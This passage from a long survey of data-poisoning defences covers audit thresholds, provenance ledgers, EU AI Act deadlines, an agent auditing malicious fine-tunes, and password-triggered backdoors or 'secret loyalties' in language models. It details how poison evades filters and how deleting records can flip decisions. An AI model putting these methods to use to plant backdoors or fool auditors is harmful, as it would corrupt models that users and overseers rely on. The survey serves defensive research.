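An auditor also has to decide what to do with an example that is probably clean but might not be. Let p be the probability that it is poisoned, c the cost of losing a clean example, and m the cost of missing a poisoned one. Flagging costs (1 − p)c on average and keeping costs pm, so the auditor should flag when

p > c / (c + m)

Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, prove this rule for a regulator deciding which employers to investigate for racial discrimination. If missing a poisoned example is 20 times as bad as losing a clean one, the threshold is a 1/21, or 4.8%, probability that the example is poisoned.

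The rule requires a probability, not just a suspicion score. Suppose a test flags 90% of poisoned examples and 1% of clean ones. If one example in 1,000 is poisoned, a flagged example has an 8.3% probability of being poisoned, and the auditor should delete it. If one in 10,000 is poisoned, the probability falls to 0.9%, and the auditor should keep it. Kline and Walters, studying hiring discrimination, found that a conventional significance test, which ignores how common discrimination is, produced mostly false accusations. Their own rule, with ten fictitious job applications per employer, would catch 7% to 10% of discriminating employers while accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others.

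An auditor who follows the rule may still delete mostly clean data, because the rule treats misses as serious. The share of clean examples among those flagged can be as high as m/(c + m), which is 95% with the values of c and m above.

For a data audit, p also depends on how the attacker responds. To compute p, the auditor needs to know how often poison would get a given score, and an attacker who anticipates the rule will choose poison that scores low. The auditor can use the simulated attacks from adversarial risk analysis instead of the record of past attacks that Kline and Walters' approach would require.

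#### When damage doesn't add up

The threshold rule assumes that total loss is the sum of separate losses, one per example. This is reasonable for employers, since failing to investigate one doesn't change the harm done by another. But poisoned examples do their harm in combination. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents, the figure that Graf and colleagues used. If 300 have survived the audit, catching one more doesn't stop the attack, but if exactly 250 have, it does. So m has no fixed value, because the loss from missing one example depends on what else the auditor has missed.

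Clean examples can interact with the poison too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but produced a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was answering in German, and a model trained only on the poisoned lists never did so. For a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when an intermediate share of the data was poisoned and nearly absent when all or none of it was.

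The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples learns to associate the behaviour with the task as a whole rather than with the trigger. From matching clean examples, it learns not to produce the behaviour when the trigger is absent. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect.

Here, deleting matching clean examples may weaken the backdoor, which would make c negative. In a dataset that is almost all poison, deleting some of the poison may move the mixture towards the share of poison at which the backdoor is strongest, which would make m negative. An auditor would have to estimate the damage from whole sets of retained examples, and there are far too many sets to check individually.

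### Trading damage against detection

In the example with s, the attacker weighs the gain from stronger poison against the risk that an audit will catch it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built the same trade-off into an attack on models that predict a number, such as a house price. Their attacker chooses poison to maximise

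α × (the model's error on clean data) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. Risk is measured by taking the line that fits the clean data (or its equivalent in many dimensions) and shifting it up and down by one standard deviation of the ordinary errors. Poison near either shifted line is low-risk because it looks like a normal noisy observation, but it can still pull the fit in the attacker's direction. Damage and risk are also rescaled, because otherwise one dominates and the poison jumps abruptly from extreme to ordinary as α falls.

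This attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the victim uses. They expect only that most defences reject examples with large errors.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use. The training sets had between 253 and 9,868 examples. Poison made up between 0% and 45% of the data, and each result is an average over ten random splits. They compared several defences:

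- TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does.
- SEVER looks for examples that pull the model's parameters in an unusual common direction.
- Proda fits models to many small random groups of examples and keeps the model with the lowest error.
- DUTI compares the data with a small trusted set.

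Attacks with a higher α did more damage when there was no defence. Defences often left the model worse than training on all the data would have, and at α = 0.1 most of them did. Even at α = 1, where the poison was most visible, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss some poisoned examples at about 24% poison, even though the experimenters gave it the exact number of poisoned examples. This probably happened because the fitted line had moved so far towards the poison that clean examples had errors as large as the poisoned ones. Enough poison can shift a class average in a similar way.

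Some of the harm may come from how the experimenters set up the defences. Most of the defences must be told what share of examples to reject, and the experimenters set this to 40% at every level of poisoning. When only 5% of the data is poisoned, rejecting 40% means losing clean examples that make up at least 35% of the data. A defender who expected less poison would reject a smaller share and might get better results than these.

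Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' defence, BayesClean, needs no quota. It fits a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each prediction, and rejects examples too far outside that range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the uncertainty and widens the range, so the filter accepts larger deviations. BayesClean beat most other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, and was competitive with them against small amounts of aggressive poison. However, nobody designed the attack to evade BayesClean, and an attacker who knew the rule could place poison near the edge of the range.

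These results support modelling the attacker, because the best defence depends on α and the amount of poison, and the defender can observe neither. An adversarial risk analyst would assign probabilities to both and choose the defence with the lowest expected error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report each combination separately, so whether averaging over the combinations would pick a good defence is still untested.

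### How many steps ahead

A thoughtful attacker may form a belief about the audit by imagining the auditor's reasoning. The auditor then has to imagine the attacker imagining the auditor, and so on. Level-k reasoning limits this regress. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. For higher levels, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) defines a level-k player as one who assumes that the opponent reasons at level k − 1.

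Take the same payoffs as before, with audits costing 20 and full-strength poison doing 100 points of damage if missed.

| Level | Player | Expects | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Auditor | Nothing in particular | Audits 10% of the time out of habit |
| 1 | Attacker | An audit 10% of the time | Attacks at full strength |
| 2 | Auditor | A full-strength attack | Always audits |
| 3 | Attacker | A certain audit | Doesn't attack |
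| 4 | Auditor | No attack | Never audits |
| 5 | Attacker | No audit | Attacks at full strength |

The choices repeat in a cycle, as they did in Ou and Samavi's game with fixed filters. Thinking further ahead isn't always better. Against a level-1 attacker, a level-4 auditor loses 100, while a level-2 auditor loses only 20, from running the audit.

The auditor therefore needs to estimate how many levels deep attackers reason. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. The auditor can also assign probabilities to several levels. In the table, auditing is worthwhile if the chance of a full-strength attack is above 20%. If the same attacker returns repeatedly, Rios Insua and colleagues suggest raising the probability of whichever level best predicted each move.

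Human limits may not apply to an attacker who uses software. *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) ties the level of reasoning to computing power instead. The attacker slightly alters every batch of data as it reaches the model, and the defender alters it again before training. Both predict how a change to the data will affect the trained model by computing gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error responds to small changes. A level-k player can use gradients up to order k (the rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on). The computation required grows exponentially with k, so a player's computing power limits how far ahead they can reason.

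This produced strong attacks and defences on standard image datasets. But the defender in these experiments repairs data without choosing which examples to remove, and has clean validation data to guide the repairs. The work shows how to compute level-k reasoning for training data, but not how many levels a real poisoner uses.

### An attacker who wants one decision

Some attackers want to change a particular decision and don't care about a model's overall accuracy. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who wants a Bayesian analyst to take a chosen action. The analyst combines prior beliefs with data into a posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. An earlier attack, in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and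 Replication* (2025), required the attacker to specify the entire posterior they wanted the analyst to reach, but an attacker such as a developer who wants to avoid a building regulation has no reason to care about most of it.

The attacker gives each record i a weight w_i: 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it, and 2 adds a copy. Let g(θ) be how much better the unwanted action is than the wanted one if the unknown quantities have the values θ. The analyst switches to the wanted action when the posterior average of g falls below zero. Naveiro and colleagues show that this average responds to a record's weight at the rate

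Cov(g(θ), log π(X_i | θ))

Here π(X_i | θ) is the probability of record i given θ, and the covariance is over the posterior. A record with a large positive covariance is most probable under the values of θ that favour the unwanted action, so it is a good one to delete. The attacker recomputes these rates as the posterior shifts, because the initial ranking soon goes out of date.

In one test, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs protective work. The work costs 2,000 and the expected health cost without it is 2,188, so the regulator orders it. The attacker deletes the records of seven homes, all in other counties. The expected health cost falls to 1,976, so the regulator no longer orders the work. The attack works because the model uses data from other counties to help estimate radon levels in counties with few measurements.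 In another test, deleting 20 of 152 soil samples along the river Meuse cut the estimated effect of frequent flooding on zinc contamination from 0.42 to 0.05, and the 95% interval then included zero.

An auditor who examines the remaining records one by one has nothing to flag, since every record is genuine. The Meuse attacker didn't delete only the obvious extremes, either. By thinking about the attacker's goal, the auditor can at least work out where to look. An auditor who suspects a developer could run the same search as the attacker to find how few deletions would reverse the decision. Naveiro and colleagues point out that their method can be used this way to check how robust a conclusion is.

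The radon attack was nearly a best case for the attacker, who knew all the data, the prior and the regulator's utility. Naveiro and colleagues also chose Lake County because the original decision was close. Reversing a decision with a wider margin would take more deletions, which the regulator might notice.

### Where the probabilities come from

The obvious objection is that nobody knows what an anonymous poisoner believes. Banks and colleagues say the distribution over the opponent's actions is the hardest quantity to obtain in practice. By their count, a defender who reasons at level 2 has to assess seven things: the defender's own utility and probabilities for the outcomes, the attacker's utility and probabilities for them, and what the attacker thinks the defender wants, expects and believes about the attacker. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*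 (2021) makes explicit that the defender also has to choose a mathematical form for the attacker's utility before putting probabilities on its parameters.

Mistakes in these judgements lead to mistakes in the defence. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) notes that the recommended defence is optimal against the attacker the defender predicts, who may differ from the real one. In the audit example, the defender lost 80 points through false confidence about a single belief. It is also hard to learn from experience with poisoning, because so few real attacks have been confirmed. According to Naveiro and colleagues, the Bayesian defences that model an attacker deal with manipulated inputs to finished models, and extending them to poisoned training data is a next step.

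Supporters reply that the game theorist also needs the attacker's utilities and probabilities, and has to treat them as exactly known, whereas a distribution over them allows for uncertainty. Rios Insua and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which game solutions based on single estimates were unstable, while solutions that allowed for uncertainty tended to be more robust. Likewise, in the audit example, the defender who spread probability over four beliefs chose to audit and so avoided the worst loss.

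This reply is convincing only if the distribution is wide enough to include the real attacker. A defender who doubts this can make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over every prior they consider possible, as Kline and Walters do when their data can't settle how common discrimination is. In the audit example, if the defender always audits, their total loss is at most 45 whatever strength the attacker chooses, and every lower audit rate has a higher worst-case loss. But that limit covers only the attacks in the model. A developer who deletes genuine records isn't choosing any value of s, so no distribution over s would prepare the auditor for that attack.

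## The case for tracking where data came from and testing the trained model

The simplest argument for keeping provenance records is that they can reveal deletions. If a developer deletes seven genuine radon records from a set of 919, nothing false is left behind, so an auditor could read all the remaining 912 without finding the attack. With a log of the original 919, the auditor could detect the deletion by comparing the two counts.

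Supporters of this view want the defender to read the data, keep records of where it came from, and test the trained model, because an attacker can build poison from examples that are each harmless. Draganov and colleagues' filters flagged such examples about as often as clean text.

### What goes into the record

The most detailed official description is in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that IC3 also published. It relies on two standard tools. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. A digital signature shows which key holder approved a given hash. With these, the developer can keep a tamper-proof record:

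1. When data arrives, the developer logs its source and hash and signs the entry.
2. Anyone who later changes an example, even by cropping a picture, stores the result as a new entry, notes the change and signs it.
3. Nobody can rewrite old entries. A common way to ensure this is to include each entry's hash in the next one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link.
4. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and search the whole database for changes.

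Such a record exposes some attacks and is blind to others.

| Attack | What the auditor sees in the record |
|---|---|
| An insider adds files after collection | Files with no signed entry |
| An insider deletes genuine records | Entries with no matching data |
| The new owner of an expired domain swaps a picture that a dataset lists | A hash that differs from the published one |
| A vandal edits a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | Nothing wrong |
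| A stranger posts poison in a comment section before the crawl | Nothing wrong |
| A labeller signs false labels | Nothing wrong |

The first three attackers change the data after someone has recorded it. The last three supply poison through a source the developer already accepts, so the poison is already in the data when it is recorded. An insider with a valid signing key can do the same, although the signature will point to them. For Wikipedia, the NSA suggests freezing edits until moderators review them, but concedes that subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer.

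Provenance is still useful after an attack of this kind. Once the developer finds one poisoned example, they can look up everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. Provenance also lets them enforce the limits on each source that make a certificate useful.

### Developers with and without a full record

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, examines how much a full record of where training data came from would help a company building the most capable models. It focuses mainly on "secret loyalty", in which a model covertly advances someone's interests, either all the time or only after it sees a password. A milder attack plants a password that switches off the model's safeguards. The note compares three levels of protection.

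| Protection | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can swap the deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, where an insider needn't poison anything because they can just replace the model.

Plans A and B differ in whether an attacker can insert untracked data. Under Plan A they can't, so any poison has to be in data that the defender holds. The defender can filter that data before training, or keep it and use it to decide what to test in the finished model. Under Plan B, an attacker can insert data that the defender never sees, so the auditor has to find an unknown password by questioning the model. Forethought expects Plan B to prove insufficient in the end.

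To find out how well either plan works, it proposes rounds of attack and defence. For Plan A they go as follows:

1. The experimenters give the defenders Plan A's protections.
2. The defenders set up the best data filters and model audits they know, then freeze them.
3. The attackers try to plant the most harmful behaviour they can get past those defences. Forethought would start with the password that switches off safeguards, as the easiest of the attacks.
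4. If the attackers fail, the experimenters give them more power, such as adding large amounts of poison at any stage, practising against the frozen defences, or looking inside the half-trained model.
5. When an attack works, the experimenters freeze it and the defenders revise their methods. If the defenders can now win reliably, everyone returns to step 3.
6. If they can't, the experimenters give them a small extra protection, such as records of each example's origin or secrecy about the filter, and the rounds continue.

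The data's origin appears only in step 6 because Plan A's basic record covers what went into training, but not necessarily where it came from. The attackers adapt from step 4 onwards, unlike those in most tests of filters.

For Plan B, Forethought would start with password-triggered loyalties and spend more time on extra help for the defenders, who might get more computing power, the right to retrain the model after the attackers have finished, or a description of the hidden goal. The defenders could, for example, plant ten passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, hoping that it also learns to ignore the attackers' unknown password.

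Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It considers Plan A the better long-term solution, but thinks companies are most likely to be stuck with Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. These percentages are one researcher's judgement, and the note includes no experiments.

### An agent that reads the data and questions the model

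Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested both reading the data and questioning the model in a more ordinary setting. Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. The company has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and wants to catch the attack before anyone uses the new model.

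Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with six tools. It can read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the original and fine-tuned models, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in standard or adapted form. It uses the tools in any order and finishes with a risk score from 0 to 10. In one audit, it read three examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and used it to send both models a harmful request. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one complied.

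The test set contained eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, and the agent audited each one 20 times with every combination of tools. Ordinary content moderation flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In one dataset, where 1% of the examples were adversarial and the rest were harmless, it flagged only harmless ones.

The detection rates below are shares of audits of malicious fine-tunes, not of poisoned examples.

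| What the agent could do | Detection, no false positives | Detection, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| Use all tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |
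| Read and question in ten audits, which a further agent reviews | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.843 |

Testing the model without reading the data found little, because many of these models misbehave only when someone asks in the right way. Letting the agent question the model as well as read the data didn't help either. The large gain came when the agent could use what it had read to adapt the benchmark, for example by putting the suspected trigger in front of every request. This is good evidence for combining the two methods, but it also shows that what the agent reads has to guide the tests.

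The headline detection rate of 56.2%, which Egler and colleagues round to 50% in their conclusion, depends on allowing one false alarm. Five harmless fine-tunes audited 20 times each make 100 audits, so a single false alarm is a 1% false-positive rate. If the company allows none, detection with all tools falls from 90 of the 160 malicious audits to 10. The two other strong configurations barely change and might be the safer choice.

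False alarms also matter because most customers are honest. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, a job flagged at these rates would have only about a 5% chance of being malicious, so a person would need to review it before the company turned the customer away. Some alarms weren't clearly wrong. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests, and a strong enough auditor can prompt an ordinary model into misbehaving.

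The hardest attack to detect used only number sequences written by a misaligned model. The agent sometimes flagged it, often because the instructions accompanying the numbers looked like a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round safeguards. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent with irrelevant training documents, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, perhaps with examples that tell the auditor to ignore the evidence. The auditor could also improve, since Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model and stronger ones now exist. This experiment doesn't show which side gains more from better models.

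### An honest training run on dishonest data

An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the data or the model. Cryptographers have therefore built schemes in which a company proves facts about a model while keeping it private. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes its model and training data without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a model h, training data S_train and n test cases in S_audit, the statement might be

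h = Train(S_train), and (1/n) Σ 1[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ t

The first part means that the company ran the agreed training procedure on the committed data. The second means that the model's error rate on the audit cases is at most t.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bad model can pass an audit and have a valid proof of training. For example, an insurer that saves money by denying claims and has seen the audit cases in advance can build a training set in which those cases have the right answers and slightly altered copies of them have the answer "deny". A decision tree trained on this set in the normal way gets the audit cases right and denies nearly everything else. The proof of training is valid because the insurer did train honestly. The fault is in the data, and all the proof establishes about the data is that the insurer used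 it.

In experiments by Luck and colleagues, a model could be over 99% accurate on the audit cases but under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. Adding extra copies of the audit cases let the forged training set pass a standard statistical test for whether two datasets have the same average. They also examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

In these results, the company itself is the attacker and controls all the training data, so they don't measure ordinary poisoning, where an outsider usually controls a small share. But the logical gap is the same in both cases, since a developer who trains honestly on data that a supplier has poisoned can still produce a flawless proof of training.

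Luck and colleagues' remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases. The auditor passes the model if its error on those cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance variation in the sample. With t = 5%, δ = 2% and n = 10,000 cases, the pass mark is 7%. A model whose true error is above 9% would then pass with a probability of at most 2exp(−2nδ²), which is less than 0.1%.

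This fixes tests of average accuracy, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor, since freshly drawn ordinary cases don't contain the trigger. Luck and colleagues also mention a possible link to provenance, in which each person in a dataset could sign their own record and the company could prove that every record has a different signer. That would stop the company from secretly duplicating records, though a signer could still submit a false record. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

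### Guidance and law

The US guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, a notice from the cybersecurity agency CISA dated 22 May 2025, recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Besides the signed ledger, NSA and its partners advise buyers to require suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise, because a supplier who has never checked for compromised data can truthfully say it knows of none. The guidance also recommends filtering out anomalies before training, but calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

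The European Union has gone further and written a duty into law, though it doesn't yet apply. Under Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protection of high-risk AI systems against AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. This requirement doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could rely on filters, provenance, tests of the model or a mixture.

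The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, are

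- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amending text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps the wording of Article 15 but exempts systems already on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep selling a system that it trained on poisoned data in 2026 without ever having to comply with Article 15. A provider may also be able to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, where the two overlap.

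General-purpose models fall under Article 55 instead, and the Act's rules for them have applied since August 2025. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in both articles.

### Old data, privacy and cost

Much existing training data has no records, and pages crawled from the web never had an approved original to hash. NSA and its partners admit this. They suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. Neither suggestion suits a developer of large language models. Requiring many copies would exclude most original writing, and an attacker could plant the copies by posting in thousands of comment sections. A developer can do better by hashing an old corpus now and treating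 any data without a known origin as less trustworthy. The hash can't verify the corpus's past, but it will reveal any later additions.

Tracking where data came from conflicts with privacy in two ways. First, a log of who wrote what is itself sensitive. The NSA recommends masking personal details or adding statistical noise, but warns that such techniques can take a lot of computation and that noise can reduce accuracy. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data completely, but then the auditor again faces the problem that Luck and colleagues found. Second, people may have a right to have their data deleted, which is a problem if nobody can remove an entry from the ledger. The developer can instead store the data outside the ledger, delete it from there and log the deletion, but a later auditor then can't read the deleted data that the model learned from.

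The cost of testing looks manageable, at least for fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues' simpler audits, which used only reading and questioning, cost about $1 each, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job, though the better configurations cost more. Recording every example that goes into a frontier model is a much bigger engineering project. Forethought replies that AI will be able to speed up the work by the time catastrophic poisoning becomes possible. That may be true, but Forethought also lists a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers, so a company that used AI to build these records might be relying on the attacker to keep them.

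## Does effective poison have to look unusual?

Filtering works only if any poison that changes a model much also differs measurably from clean data. Koh and colleagues challenged this premise by building poison that passes the filters' tests. They attacked linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and classify an input by whether the sum is positive or negative. The defender could use any of five filters: distance to the class centroid, slab, training loss, distance from a low-rank subspace, or nearest neighbours.

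### Five filters and 3% poison

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender uses one of five filters to delete the most suspicious 5% of each class. Since the attacker may not know which filter the defender will use, Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the same poison raised the error rate substantially under all five.

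On Enron, a set of 4,137 emails for training spam filters, about 124 poisoned emails raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. On the IMDB film reviews, 750 poisoned reviews raised it from 12% to 29%. The data filters deleted more examples than the attacker had planted, but they deleted the wrong ones.

Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, all failed in these tests. Filters had seemed effective partly because nobody had tried hard to get past them.

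### Why the poison passed

An attacker can get past the nearest-neighbour filter by putting the poison in a tight cluster, where no example is isolated. A dense cluster can also create one of the main directions of variation that the subspace filter treats as normal. Because fitting one example in the cluster fits them all, the model is also more likely to fit the poison, which lowers the training loss that another filter relies on.

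Koh and colleagues proved that clustered poison can do as much damage as poison spread over many positions, at least for two-class support vector machines (the linear classifiers they attacked) and logistic regression. Training settles where the pulls of all the examples balance. With the hinge loss, an example x with label y pulls the parameters in the direction yx, unless the model already classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin, in which case it has no pull. Poison therefore matters only through its total pull, and the attacker can replace all the pulling examples in a class with copies of their average. If the filter accepts everything that lies between two acceptable examples, it accepts the average too. Two distinct examples, one per class, can then reproduce any attack without increasing the amount of poison. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't stop this, since slightly different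 copies work almost as well.

Clustering doesn't fool the centroid and slab filters, because 3% poison can't move a class average very far. For these filters, the attacker turns the filter's own rule into a constraint:

maximise L(θ̂; D_test) subject to |D_p| = ε|D_c| and D_p ⊆ F

Here L is the loss on the test set D_test, D_c is the clean data, D_p is the poison, F is the set of examples that the filter accepts, and θ̂ is what the defender learns from the clean and poisoned data together. The stability of the averages now helps the attacker, who can compute F once from the clean data and expect it to stay nearly right. Updating F as the poison changed raised the error by only a few points.

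The problem is still slow to solve directly, because every change to the poison changes the trained parameters θ̂. Koh and colleagues found it faster to first choose harmful parameters that get many test examples wrong but still fit the training data fairly well, and then look for acceptable poison examples that make training produce those parameters. On Enron, this method reached an error rate of 17% in 27 seconds, while a direct search took 286 minutes.

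#### Low loss and regularisation

An attacker who starts from the harmful parameters can also make the poison easy to fit, by requiring every poisoned example to have a low loss under those parameters. If training then ends up near them, the model fits the poison well, and the loss filter deletes other examples instead. In one attack on Enron against the loss filter, adding this requirement raised the error rate from 10.0% to 23.7%.

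Stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the defender used the centroid filter, even though regularisation penalises large parameters and so limits how far any single example can move the model. A strongly regularised model is less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time, so it loses more accuracy on clean data when it fits the poison. Weak regularisation wasn't safe either, since one attack still produced an error rate of 22% at a tenth of the strength the attacker had planned for.

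#### Where the attacks were weaker

The loss filter regained much of its effectiveness when the attacker was wrong about how the defender would train. If the defender made only one pass over the data, or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, this filter cut the damage considerably, while the other four filters did not. Not knowing the test set hurt the attacker less, and the best attack on Enron still reached 19.0%.

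Image data was also harder to attack. The error rate rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed on MNIST-1-7. These are the two datasets for which Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated useful certificates. Koh and colleagues suggest that the text datasets are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

The more features examples have, the further poison can move a dataset's average without being unusually far from it. Suppose examples have 10,000 independent features that each vary by about 1. A typical clean example is then about 100 from the average, because small deviations in thousands of features add up. Clean examples deviate in different directions, so their deviations mostly cancel. If an attacker poisons 3% of the dataset and places all the poison 100 away in the same direction, each distance looks ordinary, but the average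 moves by 3. With 100 features, the same plan would move it by only 0.3. A spectral filter would detect such a crude alignment. But examples at ordinary distances can still do harm in combination, so Koh and colleagues doubt that better detectors of unusual examples would be enough.

"Normal" here means normal according to an automated score. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, and a person might well have rejected them.

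### Separation inside a deep network

Filters for deep networks use the network's own features, where Tran and colleagues expected training to make a trigger stand out. Qi, Xie and colleagues began by confirming this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). In six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, the poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate groups. The filter SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every attack, along with 0.2% of the clean images.

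They then designed two attacks to prevent the separation. Some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer predicts the attacker's class, and the network is less likely to amplify it. This would normally weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by planting faint or partial triggers in the training data and using a stronger one on the finished model.

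In the table, a higher silhouette score means that the poisoned and clean images are more separate.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Success without a filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 0.47 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend (a faint overlaid image) | 0.26 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive version of Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
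| Adaptive version with patches | 0.09 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

Spectral signatures removed at most 13.3% of the poison in the two adaptive attacks, and activation clustering removed none.

However, poisoned and clean images still differed when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best straight boundary between them, though much less than in ordinary attacks. The filters failed because they had to find that boundary without the labels. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference completely.

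### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argued that the difficulty is more basic than the weaknesses of any particular filter. They pasted hats onto cats in the ImageNet photo collection and left the labels alone. The trained classifier then tended to label other things as cats when the picture included a hat. All the altered training pictures were plausible and correctly labelled. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could also make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had changed its training data. A trigger is one more feature that predicts a label, and it's impossible to tell from the data alone which features someone planted.

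Every detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about clean data or the attack. Filters in feature space rely on poisoned examples being separated from clean ones. Other detectors rely on the trigger being small, or on poison lowering accuracy on clean data. Voting certificates require most useful features to appear in more examples than the attacker can plant. That condition fails for the many rare features that good models use. An attacker who knows which assumption a detector relies on can try to violate it.

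Khaddaj and colleagues preferred an assumption that is hard to violate without spoiling the attack, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be how strongly a model gives the label in the data to examples with a certain feature, when its training set contained k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor needs g to be low with no poison and high with all of it, so at some point in between, adding one more poisoned example must raise g by a large amount. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, it would make a better backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to prefer flagging the weaker, planted feature.

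To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then generally deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the data. In eight experiments, accuracy on images with the trigger was afterwards within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the first experiment, the backdoor had cut accuracy on triggered images to 20%, and the new method restored it to 85%. SPECTRE left it at 20%, although it had a near-perfect record against ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests. This suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up, even for crude poison.

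The assumption can also fail when there is too much poison. At 5% poison, half of the poisoned images were already enough for a full backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC of the strength estimates was 0.609. Training on random 30% samples raised it to 0.993, but a defender wouldn't normally know to make that change.

#### A theorem on the other side

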